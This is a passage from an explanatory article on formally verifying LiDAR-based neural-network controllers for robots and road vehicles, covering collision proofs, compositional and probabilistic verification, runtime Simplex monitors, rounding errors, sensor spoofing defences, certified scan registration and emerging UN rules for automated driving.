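Only $d_8$ is new. The target's distance stays the same, and its direction changes by 30 degrees. The query tests whether the network can output right for the first scan and left for the second, with every reading at least 20 cm. Two more queries test whether the robot can keep turning the same way. They need 12 copies of the network, one for each 30-degree turn of a full circle.

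### Two networks out of 780

Amir and colleagues trained networks with three reinforcement learning methods (DDQN, Reinforce and PPO) and kept 780 that succeeded in at least 96 per cent of their training runs. These success rates gave little reason to prefer one network over another.

| Training method | Networks | Failed a collision check | Can alternate right and left forever |
|---|---|---|---|
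| DDQN | 260 | 260 | 260 |
| Reinforce | 260 | 256 | 145 |
| PPO | 260 | 236 | 214 |

752 networks failed at least one of the three collision checks, and 778 failed at least one of the six checks overall. The two networks that passed all six were trained with PPO. Collision queries usually took seconds, and the two-step loops usually took minutes. The 12-step loops usually took hours, and 29 per cent of them hit the 12-hour limit.

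A check fails if even one of infinitely many possible scans is bad, and a robot may rarely encounter that scan. A failed check therefore doesn't mean that the robot crashes often, though Amir and colleagues reproduced some of the failures on a real Turtlebot.

They then used the verifier to choose between the two survivors. They repeatedly halved a range of distances to find how close an obstacle straight ahead can be before each network stops choosing forward. One network still drives forward with an obstacle just over 42 cm away, while the other never does so at less than 88 cm. The more cautious network could not drive straight up to a target 50 cm in front of a wall.

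An ordinary search for failures, which repeatedly adjusts the scan to favour the wrong action, found 1,421 collision violations, while Marabou found 2,126. The comparison is a little unfair to the search, which started only once per query, from the middle of the allowed ranges. Running the search from more starting points would probably have found more violations, but it could not have proved, as Marabou did, that the remaining 214 queries have no violation.

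### Why passing is not enough

A rule about single decisions could in principle guarantee this robot's safety from any starting position. The robot turns on the spot and drives only 5 cm at a time, so if it never chose to drive forward with something in its way, it would never hit a stationary obstacle. The collision checks come close to this rule but leave several gaps.

If the robot faces a flat wall 16 cm away, the rays 30 degrees to either side read $16/\cos 30° \approx 18.5$ cm. The query requires at least 20 cm on those rays, so it excludes this scan, and the proof doesn't cover a robot about to drive into a wall. It also doesn't cover obstacles between the rays. At a distance of 18.5 cm, neighbouring rays are almost 10 cm apart, which is enough room for a chair leg.

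The most serious gap comes from a safety margin that makes the check easier to pass. Amir and colleagues counted a violation only if the output for forward exceeded the others by a set margin. To compare the training methods fairly, they set the margin separately for each method, so that it was larger than the winning action's lead in 75 per cent of sampled decisions. A network can therefore pass the check and still choose to drive into the obstacle, as long as forward wins by less than the margin.

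The loop checks have a similar limit. They only detect robots that turn on the spot, so they miss a robot that drives around the same table forever.

So these checks are much better at rejecting networks than at certifying them. For a vehicle that responds late, like the corridor robot with the slow motor, even a perfect one-step rule would not be enough.

### Joining two pieces of track

One can cover a longer drive by proving each piece of track separately and making sure that the pieces fit together. Suppose we have these two proofs, with invented numbers for the car's distance from the centre line and the error in its heading:

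| Segment | The car may start within | The car then ends within |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 20 cm and 5° | 10 cm and 2° |
| Turn | 15 cm and 3° | 18 cm and 4° |

Every state in which the car can leave the straight lies in the turn's starting set, so the two proofs combine into one for a straight followed by a turn. The turn's end states also lie in the straight's starting set, so the proofs cover any number of alternating straights and turns. But they don't cover two turns in a row, because the car may leave the first turn 18 cm off centre, and the proof for a turn allows it to start at most 15 cm off centre.

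Computer scientists call this *assume-guarantee* reasoning, because each proof assumes something about the start of a segment and guarantees something about its end. A track with a thousand segments needs no more proofs than one with two, provided it contains only these kinds of segment and each segment's guarantee satisfies the next one's assumption.

Ivanov and colleagues used this rule in their 2021 proof for any sequence of straights and four kinds of turns. Their car has a separate steering network for each kind of segment, and another network uses the LiDAR scan to choose between them. That choice can be wrong, for instance when the corner of a sharp turn is still out of the scanner's range and the hallway looks straight. The proof covers these mistakes and shows that the car gets through the turn even if it uses the wrong steering network for a while. It took the 36,500 processor hours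 mentioned earlier.

### A table of mistakes instead of a scanner model

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) joins segments in the same way but gives only a probability of failure. It studies a simulated F1Tenth car (also called the F1/10). A network estimates the car's state from 21 LiDAR rays, and a fixed rule uses that estimate to steer.

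For each state, they run the network on 1,000 simulated scans and count how often it outputs each position, instead of analysing its weights or writing down the ray formulas. If it outputs the right position 950 times and a position too far left 50 times, their model uses probabilities of 95 and 5 per cent. The closed loop then becomes a *Markov chain*, in which the current state determines the probability of every possible next state. From this chain they compute how likely the car is to fail in a segment and, if it doesn't fail, where it probably ends up.

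The rule for joining two segments now includes their failure probabilities. Suppose the first fails with a probability of at most $\varepsilon_1$ and otherwise leaves the car in a condition that the second one accepts, and the second fails with a probability of at most $\varepsilon_2$. The probability of failing somewhere is then at most

$$1 - (1-\varepsilon_1)(1-\varepsilon_2).$$

With 2 and 5 per cent, this gives 6.9 per cent. The conditions between segments are also probabilistic, such as a chance of at least 90 per cent that the car starts in the centre.

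The car moves on a coarse grid of 15 by 17 positions, with eight headings 45 degrees apart. It fails if it hits a wall or needs more than 30 steps for a segment. The table gives the highest failure probability for several tracks. The second column is for a car with at least a 90 per cent chance of starting in the centre, facing straight ahead. The third is for a car with at least a 90 per cent chance of starting on the right-hand side.

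| Segments | Start in the centre | Start on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Four straights | 0% | 0% |
| Four right turns | 6.9% | 21.3% |
| Four left turns | 33.8% | 80.4% |
| Right, straight, straight, right | 6.0% | 20.3% |
| Right, straight, straight, left | 51.4% | 51.3% |

The last two tracks differ only in their final turn, so with a central start the first three segments can account for at most 6 of the 51.4 percentage points, and the left turn for at least 45. That is more than four left turns in a row produce from the same start. The earlier segments apparently leave the car in a bad position for the left turn, so analysing that turn only from the centre of the track would have badly underestimated the danger.

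Watson and colleagues also derive a bound for segments in any order, $1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$ for $k$ segments. With all three kinds of segment, the smallest $\varepsilon$ for which their method worked was 74 per cent, so the bound reaches 93 per cent after two segments. Without left turns, $\varepsilon$ falls to 13 per cent and the bound for four segments is 43 per cent. But the table gives only 6.9 per cent for four right turns from the centre, a route that meets the bound's conditions. The bound is loose because it assigns every segment the highest failure probability that its starting condition permits.

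Preparing the segments took six minutes on a laptop. That is an enormous saving over the 2021 proof, but it depends on several simplifications:

- The controller always knows which kind of segment the car is in, whereas the car in the 2021 proof has to find out from its scans.
- The model treats the counted frequencies as exact. If a mistake never appears in 1,000 scans, it has probability zero in the model, although its true rate could easily be 0.3 per cent. The zero for four straights depends on this.
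- The chance of a mistake depends only on the current kind of segment and the car's state on the grid, not on earlier mistakes. If each estimate is wrong with a probability of 10 per cent, the model gives five wrong ones in a row a chance of one in 100,000. In a real hallway, a shiny door that hides a wall at one tick will probably hide it at the next, so the chance could be close to 10 per cent.

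Watson and colleagues advise caution about the computed probabilities because the models are so abstract. The comparison between left and right turns is probably more useful to a designer than any single probability.

The pieces of a drive can also differ in conditions such as lighting, as well as in shape. In a second study, an aircraft that used a camera to taxi had a failure probability over two stretches of 3 per cent in bright light and 55 per cent in the dark. Pooling the images from both conditions gave 31 per cent, which is much too high for bright light and much too low for the dark.

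### Looking ahead while driving

A vehicle can also check as it drives whether the next few moments look dangerous, and switch to a backup controller if they do. Engineers call this the *Simplex architecture*. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the backup doesn't need to be as capable as the main controller, since it only has to keep the vehicle safe.

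Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Case Study: Runtime Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled System*, tried this with a simulated Turtlebot making a left turn, with obstacles in its way that were absent from the network's training. Every 0.2 seconds, the reachability tool POLAR-Express computed where the network could take the robot over the next few steps. If this set overlapped an obstacle, a backup controller steered the robot counterclockwise around it. The tool kept checking the network in the meantime, and the network took over again once its reachable set was clear.

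The robot moves less than 5 cm between checks, even at its top speed of 0.22 m/s, so a short horizon may seem sufficient. The table shows the results for longer horizons. We calculated the last column from the other two measurements.

| Steps ahead | Backup in use (s) | Share of the drive | Whole drive (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.0 | 27.0% | 78 |
| 15 | 22.4 | 27.9% | 80 |
| 20 | 25.2 | 30.6% | 82 |
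| 30 | 29.0 | 32.5% | 89 |

Looking further ahead reveals obstacles sooner, but it makes the robot switch to the backup sooner and take longer to finish. Some of these switches are false alarms, because the over-approximation grows with every step. A longer horizon also takes more computing time, so the checks become less frequent. Even with 10 steps, only checks using polynomials up to degree three finished within 0.2 seconds.

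The network in this study receives only three numbers, the robot's estimated position and heading, which a particle filter computes by comparing the LiDAR scan with a map. This makes the reachable set much easier to compute, because the tool needs no ray formulas. But the set starts from the estimated state as if it were exact. If the estimate is 10 cm off, the computed set is in the wrong place from the beginning and may miss an obstacle that the robot will hit. The tool could instead start from a box around the estimate, sized by a worst-case or conformal bound on the error. It would also have to allow for new errors at every later step, because the network receives a new estimate each time.

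The check also misses any obstacle that the scanner fails to detect, such as a shiny cabinet.

### A backup that can still help

Yang and colleagues assume, without proving it, that the backup always steers the robot safely around the obstacle. The backup's formula uses the position of only one obstacle, so if a wall is close behind that obstacle, circling it could take the robot into the wall.

Even a good backup fails if it takes over too late. A car that drives at 2 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s² needs 50 cm to stop. If its monitor looks only 0.2 seconds ahead, it detects a wall from at most 40 cm away, and the car hits the wall while still braking. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) calls it vital to estimate the states from which the backup can still recover, so that the main controller never takes the car outside them.

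A monitor can use such an estimate before every command. It computes where the command could take the vehicle and checks that the backup could take over safely from all of those states. If so, the vehicle carries out the command. Otherwise the backup takes over immediately, which the previous check guarantees it can do safely. With exact state estimates and a correct vehicle model, the vehicle is safe whatever the network does, provided it starts in a state where the backup is provably safe. This establishes a set of safe starting states for the backup, not for the network alone. If the backup itself has to steer by LiDAR, the proof becomes as difficult as before.

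Such a monitor doesn't have to analyse the network. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) fitted a model of the F1/10 car to measurements, added intervals for uncertainty and disturbances, and used it to check the steering commands during the drive. The monitor could treat a learned controller the same way as a conventional path tracker.

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a test whose final stage used a real Husky, a wheeled outdoor robot. Sharp turns in the track produced worst cases that the reachability analysis had not covered, but the robot still met its safety requirement. The researchers also found that their cautious estimate of the backup's safe region reduced performance, because a larger region would have let the main controller drive for longer. At one point, the robot had to stay in backup mode for 12.45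 seconds.

### Judging recorded drives

Someone without access to the network or a model of the vehicle can still check how the vehicle behaved. *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) proposes that regulators do this by writing rules about behaviour over time and using a program to score recorded drives against them.

One rule for the simulated TurtleBot, which has 24 LiDAR rays, is that if it gets within 0.5 m of an obstacle, it must be at least 0.5 m away again within 50 time steps. The score is the margin by which the robot meets or breaks the rule. If it gets no further than 0.45 m away in those 50 steps, its score is −0.05. A designer can use the scores to see which behaviour to improve and then retrain the network. The table gives the share of drives that satisfied each rule before and after retraining.

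| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No long, sharp turns | 9% | 36% |
| Reach the goal within 800 steps | 18% | 54% |
| Don't linger near an obstacle | 45% | 67% |

Sakano and colleagues report an average improvement of 43.8 percentage points across these rules and three others for a racing game. That figure seems to rest on a caption error that gives the improvement from 9 to 36 per cent as 53 points instead of 27. With the correct number, the average is 39.5 points. On a real TurtleBot, the retrained network drove a smoother path, though with more turns than in simulation.

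The retraining clearly helped, but the scores apply only to the recorded drives. Sakano and colleagues say they don't address coverage or rare events. Even if 100 independent drives all satisfied a rule, the true failure rate could still be almost 3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The result also depends on which rules the regulator wrote. None of the three TurtleBot rules directly forbids a collision, so a robot that brushes against an obstacle still satisfies the rule about lingering if it moves away in time.

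## How far are these proofs from a vehicle on a public road?

The racing-car study reached its limit at 41 rays, all in one plane. Road vehicles carry 3D scanners, and one scan can contain 100,000 points. The networks that process such scans are far larger than any in a closed-loop proof. Faster verifiers would help with the larger scans and networks, but they would not provide an exact map of a street with its traffic, which nobody has.

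### A million points per second

KITTI is a widely used collection of scans recorded by a car in ordinary traffic. *PESTO* (Yamamoto, Marchi and Tabuada, 2026) keeps only every tenth point of each scan and has about 10,000 left, so a full scan has about 100,000. At ten scans per second, the scanner records about a million points per second, while the racing car's network usually received 210 distances per second. KITTI dates from 2012, and many newer scanners record more. Even the small 16-beam scanner in *Fast and Accurate Point Cloud Registration using Trees of Gaussian Mixtures* (2018) produced 13,878 points per sweep, at about ten sweeps per second.

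Computation is the obstacle to using more rays, because the formula for a ray hitting a flat surface has the same form in three dimensions. Sun and colleagues sized their tests for planar scanners, which they say can provide readings at 270 angles. In their 12-vertex room, the number of regions was about 1.6 times the square of the number of lasers. Growth would still be quadratic with a 3D scanner if the car stays on flat ground and never turns, because each ray adds at most one line on the ground per obstacle edge. At the same rate, 100,000 rays would produce about 16 billion regions, with 100,000 formulas in each.

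Network size is also a computational obstacle. The racing car's smaller 21-ray networks have 5,633 adjustable parameters. According to *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025), perception networks can have billions, which rules out formal verification for most realistic ones. The paper reports that falsification, which searches for failures but can't prove there are none, has worked on driving systems whose networks have hundreds of millions of parameters.

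Many networks for 3D scans also sort the points into small boxes before processing them. When the car moves a centimetre, some points cross into a neighbouring box, and the network's input changes abruptly. A verifier has to check both cases for every such point, as it does for rays near a corner.

### Streets without a floor plan

A verifier has no model of the surroundings on a public road. Mitra and colleagues describe a method that computes exact camera images of a known 3D scene made of triangles. It took about an hour for the largest scenes, which had up to 800 triangle edges. A later version scales much better, but both need the scene in advance. Maps don't show parked vans or fallen branches, and a proof that covered every conceivable arrangement of obstacles would have to allow for almost every conceivable scan.

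Combining sensors raises a similar problem. Suppose a LiDAR and a camera each miss a pedestrian once in 1,000 encounters. If their errors are independent, both miss the pedestrian once in a million encounters. If fog causes all the errors of both, they could miss the pedestrian together as often as once in 1,000. Testing the sensors separately doesn't reveal which case applies, so the proof needs a model of how their errors occur together.

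It is also unclear what to prove when other road users are moving. "Never collide" is too strong, since another driver can hit a parked car, so the specification has to state what other road users may do. Suppose our car follows another, both at 20 m/s. If ours reacts after 0.2 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s², it needs 37.3 m to stop. If the car in front brakes at no more than 8 m/s², it travels at least another 25 m, so a gap of 12.3 m is enough. If the car in front may hit a stationary truck and stop instantly, we need the full 37.3 m. If a pedestrian may step out from behind any parked van, hardly any speed above walking pace is safe.

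Another reason perception networks lack a specification is that nobody can define a pedestrian or a lane marking as a formula over pixels or LiDAR points. Mitra and colleagues describe *perception contracts*, which avoid this problem by comparing the network's estimate $\hat s$ with the true state $s$. A simple contract limits $|s - \hat s|$ to 20 cm, and a more detailed one sets different limits in different places. A verifier then proves that the vehicle is safe if the contract holds.

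Researchers have used such contracts to find the conditions in which a system is safe. They start with a wide range of conditions and narrow it until the contract fits the recorded data and the proof succeeds. For an aircraft that lands using a camera, this gave safe ranges of sun angle and ambient light.

A network verifier can't prove the contract, because the true state is not one of the network's inputs. Somebody has to measure the errors instead, and Mitra and colleagues caution that the result is valid only within a narrow range of operating conditions.

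### Rounded numbers

The proofs in the earlier sections mostly treat the network as a function of real numbers, but a computer stores only finitely many digits. Here is an artificial network for a robot at a distance $r$ from a wall, with $B$ as the braking command:

$$h = \max(0,\ 16{,}777{,}220 - r), \qquad B = \max(0,\ h - 16{,}777{,}216).$$

In exact arithmetic $B = \max(0,\ 4 - r)$, so the robot starts braking 4 m from the wall. But the common 32-bit format can represent only even integers just above 16,777,216. At $r = 3.2$ the exact value of $h$ is 16,777,216.8, which the computer rounds to 16,777,216, so $B$ is 0 instead of 0.8. The robot doesn't start braking until it is less than 3 m from the wall.

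Trained networks rarely contain such large constants, and rounding a 5 m reading to 32 bits changes it by less than a thousandth of a millimetre. An ordinary network's rounding errors are therefore probably much smaller than the scanner's measurement errors. But researchers have deliberately built networks that verifiers wrongly declared safe because of rounding, so a certificate for a network from an untrusted source needs more care.

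There are two separate errors to deal with, and Sun and colleagues do not analyse the one in the solver. A solver can be made to output a proof of its answer that a much simpler program can check. In the corridor example, the solver had to show that $r \ge 8$ and $r \le 7$ contradict each other. It can prove this by rewriting the first inequality as $-r \le -8$ and adding the second, which gives the false statement $0 \le -1$.

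*Farkas' lemma* guarantees that this always works. If a finite list of linear inequalities has no solution, we can multiply each by some non-negative number and add them up to get $0 \le -1$. The solver only has to report the multipliers, and the checker repeats the sum with exact fractions. If rounding has made the multipliers too inaccurate, the check fails and the arrow stays in the graph. Marabou can record proofs based on this idea. The method of Sun and colleagues would require checking many sums, since it produced 72,051 contradictions for one region and a network of 62 neurons.

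The other error arises in the vehicle's own computer, so checking the solver doesn't remove it. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 16,777,216 twice leaves it unchanged, but adding the two 1s together first gives 16,777,218. Two processors that add in different orders can therefore compute different commands from the same network and scan. One remedy is to bound the difference between the exact and computed commands, then widen the range of commands in the reachability analysis by that bound. If engineers round the weights to 8 bits to save time, the differences can be much larger, and it is better to verify the rounded network.

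### Scans that somebody has tampered with

A LiDAR scanner calculates distance from the time its light takes to return, about 6.7 billionths of a second for each metre of distance to the object. It can register another laser's pulse as its own echo. In published experiments, attackers have used this to make scanners report objects that weren't there and miss real ones.

More computing power doesn't protect against an attacker's false LiDAR scans, because the proofs' model doesn't include them. The statistical guarantees fail too, because an attacker can wait for the worst moment. Worst-case bounds don't help either, because a phantom car 10 m ahead on an empty road is a far larger error than any useful bound allows.

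Certified defences for point-cloud networks assume a limit on the number of altered points rather than on the size of each error. One type classifies many small random samples of an object's points and takes a majority vote. Suppose the object has 1,000 points, each sample contains 16, and an attacker alters 10 points. About 85 per cent of all possible samples contain none of the altered points, so the attack can change at most 15 per cent of the votes. If "pedestrian" had 80 per cent of the votes before the attack and the runner-up had 10, "pedestrian" still wins by at least 65 to 25. In practice the defence classifies only some of the possible samples, so its guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence rather than certainty.

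With 100 altered points, more than 80 per cent of the samples could contain at least one of them, so this argument gives no guarantee. The certificate also covers only the label of an object that the system has already separated from the rest of the scan. It doesn't cover how far away the pedestrian is or whether the car will brake.

### A certified answer to "where am I?"

Some parts of a LiDAR system can be certified without a map or a closed-loop proof. One is *registration*, which determines how the vehicle moved between two scans by finding the rotation and shift that align them. Yamamoto and colleagues developed PESTO, a registration algorithm that uses no neural network and computes a worst-case bound on its own error.

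PESTO connects neighbouring points in each scan into tetrahedra, shapes with four corners. A tetrahedron's edge lengths stay the same however the scanner moves, so PESTO looks for tetrahedra with nearly equal edges in the two scans. In the tests, it kept the 30 most similar pairs and narrowed them to five by comparing the points around them. Each remaining pair gives one candidate rotation and shift. PESTO picks the candidate that makes the scans overlap most, with a small penalty for points that don't line up exactly.

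The error bound assumes that the four matched corners really are the same places, up to a limited measurement error. If $R$ is the true rotation matrix and $\hat R$ the computed one, then

$$\|R - \hat R\|_F \ \le\ 2\sqrt{1 - \sqrt{1 - \frac{\omega^2}{(S-\gamma)^2}}}.$$

The left side measures the difference between the matrices. On the right, $S$ measures how far the four points spread in the two directions where they spread least, and $\gamma$ can be made as small as we like. If each point may be off by up to $\delta$, then $\omega = 4\delta$. For small errors, the rotation error is at most about $\omega/S$ radians, so doubling the spread of the points halves the bound. With $\delta = 5$ cm and $S = 4$ m, the bound is 0.05 radians, or 2.9 degrees, which would make a wall 20 m away appear about 1 m out of place.

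On KITTI, Yamamoto and colleagues allowed each point an error of more than 10 per cent of its distance, which is over 2 m for a point 20 m away. This allowance also has to cover the gaps between rays, since two scans rarely hit exactly the same spot. They call the resulting bounds relatively conservative.

The harder assumption is that the corners match at all. In a car park with identical pillars 5 m apart, PESTO could match the wrong pillars and report a small error bound around an answer that is 5 m off. Yamamoto and colleagues leave the user to judge whether the scans overlap enough. PESTO aligned 98 per cent of scan pairs correctly when the car had moved less than 2 m, but only 69 per cent when it had moved 10 to 12 m. At the longer distance, an alignment counted as correct if it was within 5 degrees and 1.33 m. The best of the three conventional methods in the test reached 35 per cent.

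GeoTransformer, a neural network for the same task, did better than PESTO on a separate KITTI test, aligning 99 per cent of the pairs to within 10 degrees and 3 m, compared with 85 per cent for PESTO. But the network sometimes fails without warning. While the car was turning left at an intersection, the network aligned one scan correctly and got the next one badly wrong, although the two scans covered almost the same area.

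Yamamoto and colleagues therefore suggest using PESTO to supervise the network, by replacing any estimate outside PESTO's error bounds with one inside them. But by their own figures, the network was right and PESTO was wrong in at least 14 per cent of the pairs. If PESTO matched the wrong tetrahedra in those cases, its bounds may exclude the correct answer, and the supervisor would then replace a good estimate with a bad one. Supervision makes more sense for scans taken close together, where PESTO is rarely wrong.

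Speed is a smaller problem. PESTO takes 0.32 seconds per pair in Python, so at ten scans per second it can process only about every third scan. A faster version is in development. Errors also add up when the vehicle works out its position by chaining alignments. If each of 100 alignments may be off by 5 cm, the final position may be off by 5 m, before counting rotation errors.

### What regulators ask for

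In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes two texts with largely the same technical content. The UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, such as Japan and the EU members. The Global Technical Regulation is a template that each country in a wider group, including the United States and China, can choose whether to turn into law.

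The binding text is not yet in force. According to a United Nations notice (2026), it will be considered adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months of 30 July 2026. It would then enter into force at the end of January 2027, although UN News had expected this within about a month of the June vote (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The EU already has type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

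The UN rules require the system to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human. The manufacturer has to submit a *safety case*, a structured argument in which evidence supports each claim, and an authority or assessor reviews it. The rules don't set a fixed list of tests, but Inside Global Tech lists simulation, track tests and road tests as the expected evidence. The manufacturer also needs an audited safety management system and has to monitor the vehicles after they go on sale.

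Three industry standards cover related ground:

- ISO 21448 (2022) deals with hazards that arise although every part works as designed. A scanner that gets no echo from a shiny wall is a good example.
- ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies safety engineering to the AI components of road vehicles, including their training data.
- UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle has to address, without prescribing a design or a pass mark.

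None of them requires a formal proof about a neural network, and neither do the UN rules.

Regulators and verifiers also treat updates differently. A retrained network needs a new proof, and Mitra and colleagues list transferring proofs between versions as an open problem. The UN forum's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) call for renewed certification before an AI update significantly changes a certified function. A Dutch proposal listed on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, would instead check how a company develops and tests its AI, so that authorities don't have to repeat the approval for every model update.

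### One claim among several

A formal proof can still be part of a safety case, as evidence for one of its claims. Suppose the maker of a slow shuttle bus wants to argue that it won't drive into stationary obstacles. The argument might consist of these claims:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The perception system measures the distance to every obstacle on the route to within 20 cm | Tests on the route, in all permitted weather |
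| If the distance error is at most 20 cm, the braking rule stops the bus in time | Formal proof |
| The brakes are at least as strong as the proof assumes | Track tests |
| The bus runs the same program as the one in the proof | Software records and a check of the compiled program |

The braking proof covers every speed and distance within its limits. That could help the manufacturer, because the authorities check whether the analysis covers all reasonably foreseeable conditions. But if the perception system misses one obstacle in 10,000, the manufacturer can't use the braking proof to claim a lower failure rate than that.

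Monitoring after sale can test the assumptions of a proof. The UN rules require vehicles to record safety-relevant data. If the records show a distance error of 30 cm, the proof no longer covers the bus in service, even if there has been no accident.

We don't yet know how much weight an authority would give such a proof. The guidance on what counts as good evidence is a draft, which the forum may adopt in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Manufacturers also have to show that their virtual test tools are credible, and an authority could reasonably ask them to show the same for a verifier and its vehicle model.

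No developer of a deployed road vehicle appears to have published a formal safety proof for a learned controller. Waymo has described how it builds its safety case, but that description doesn't prove anything about a particular network.

### Prove the supervisor or the network?

Tabuada and Gharesifard (2025), in *Formally Correct Deep Perception For Cyber-Physical Systems*, name two ways to get guarantees for learned perception. One can prove worst-case bounds for the learned model itself, or have a supervisor correct it when necessary. They tried the second with PASTA, a predecessor of PESTO. PASTA kept a small localisation network's errors within limits, but it required convex surroundings, and a street isn't convex.

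The case for a supervisor is that its proof doesn't depend on the size of the network and still holds after the network is retrained, as with the backup controllers in the previous section. Manganaris and colleagues argue more generally that the complexity that makes learned controllers so capable also seems to limit how much confidence we can have in them. On this view, verifiers will always lag behind the networks in use, so it is better to verify a small component such as the supervisor.

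One argument for verifying the network is that a supervisor may lack the information it needs to keep the vehicle safe. Sun and colleagues argue that engineers use neural networks largely because they can process rich sensor data. A supervisor without that ability may not recognise a cyclist, and one that gets its list of obstacles from a network depends on that network being right. Braking is not always a safe fallback, for instance in the fast lane of a motorway, so the supervisor may also need to interpret traffic situations well.

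A supervisor that brakes for any LiDAR point in the vehicle's path does not need to recognize objects, and its braking rule is easy to verify. But it would also brake for steam and spray, and it would still miss shiny obstacles.

The supervisor seems the more promising part to verify for decisions about when to brake or swerve, because the proof can use a simple vehicle model and a bounded distance error. It still requires evidence about perception, which remains mostly statistical and can be weak even in simulation. Mitra and colleagues cite a study of a simulated racing car with noisy LiDAR readings, in which the guaranteed probability of safety was 75 per cent.
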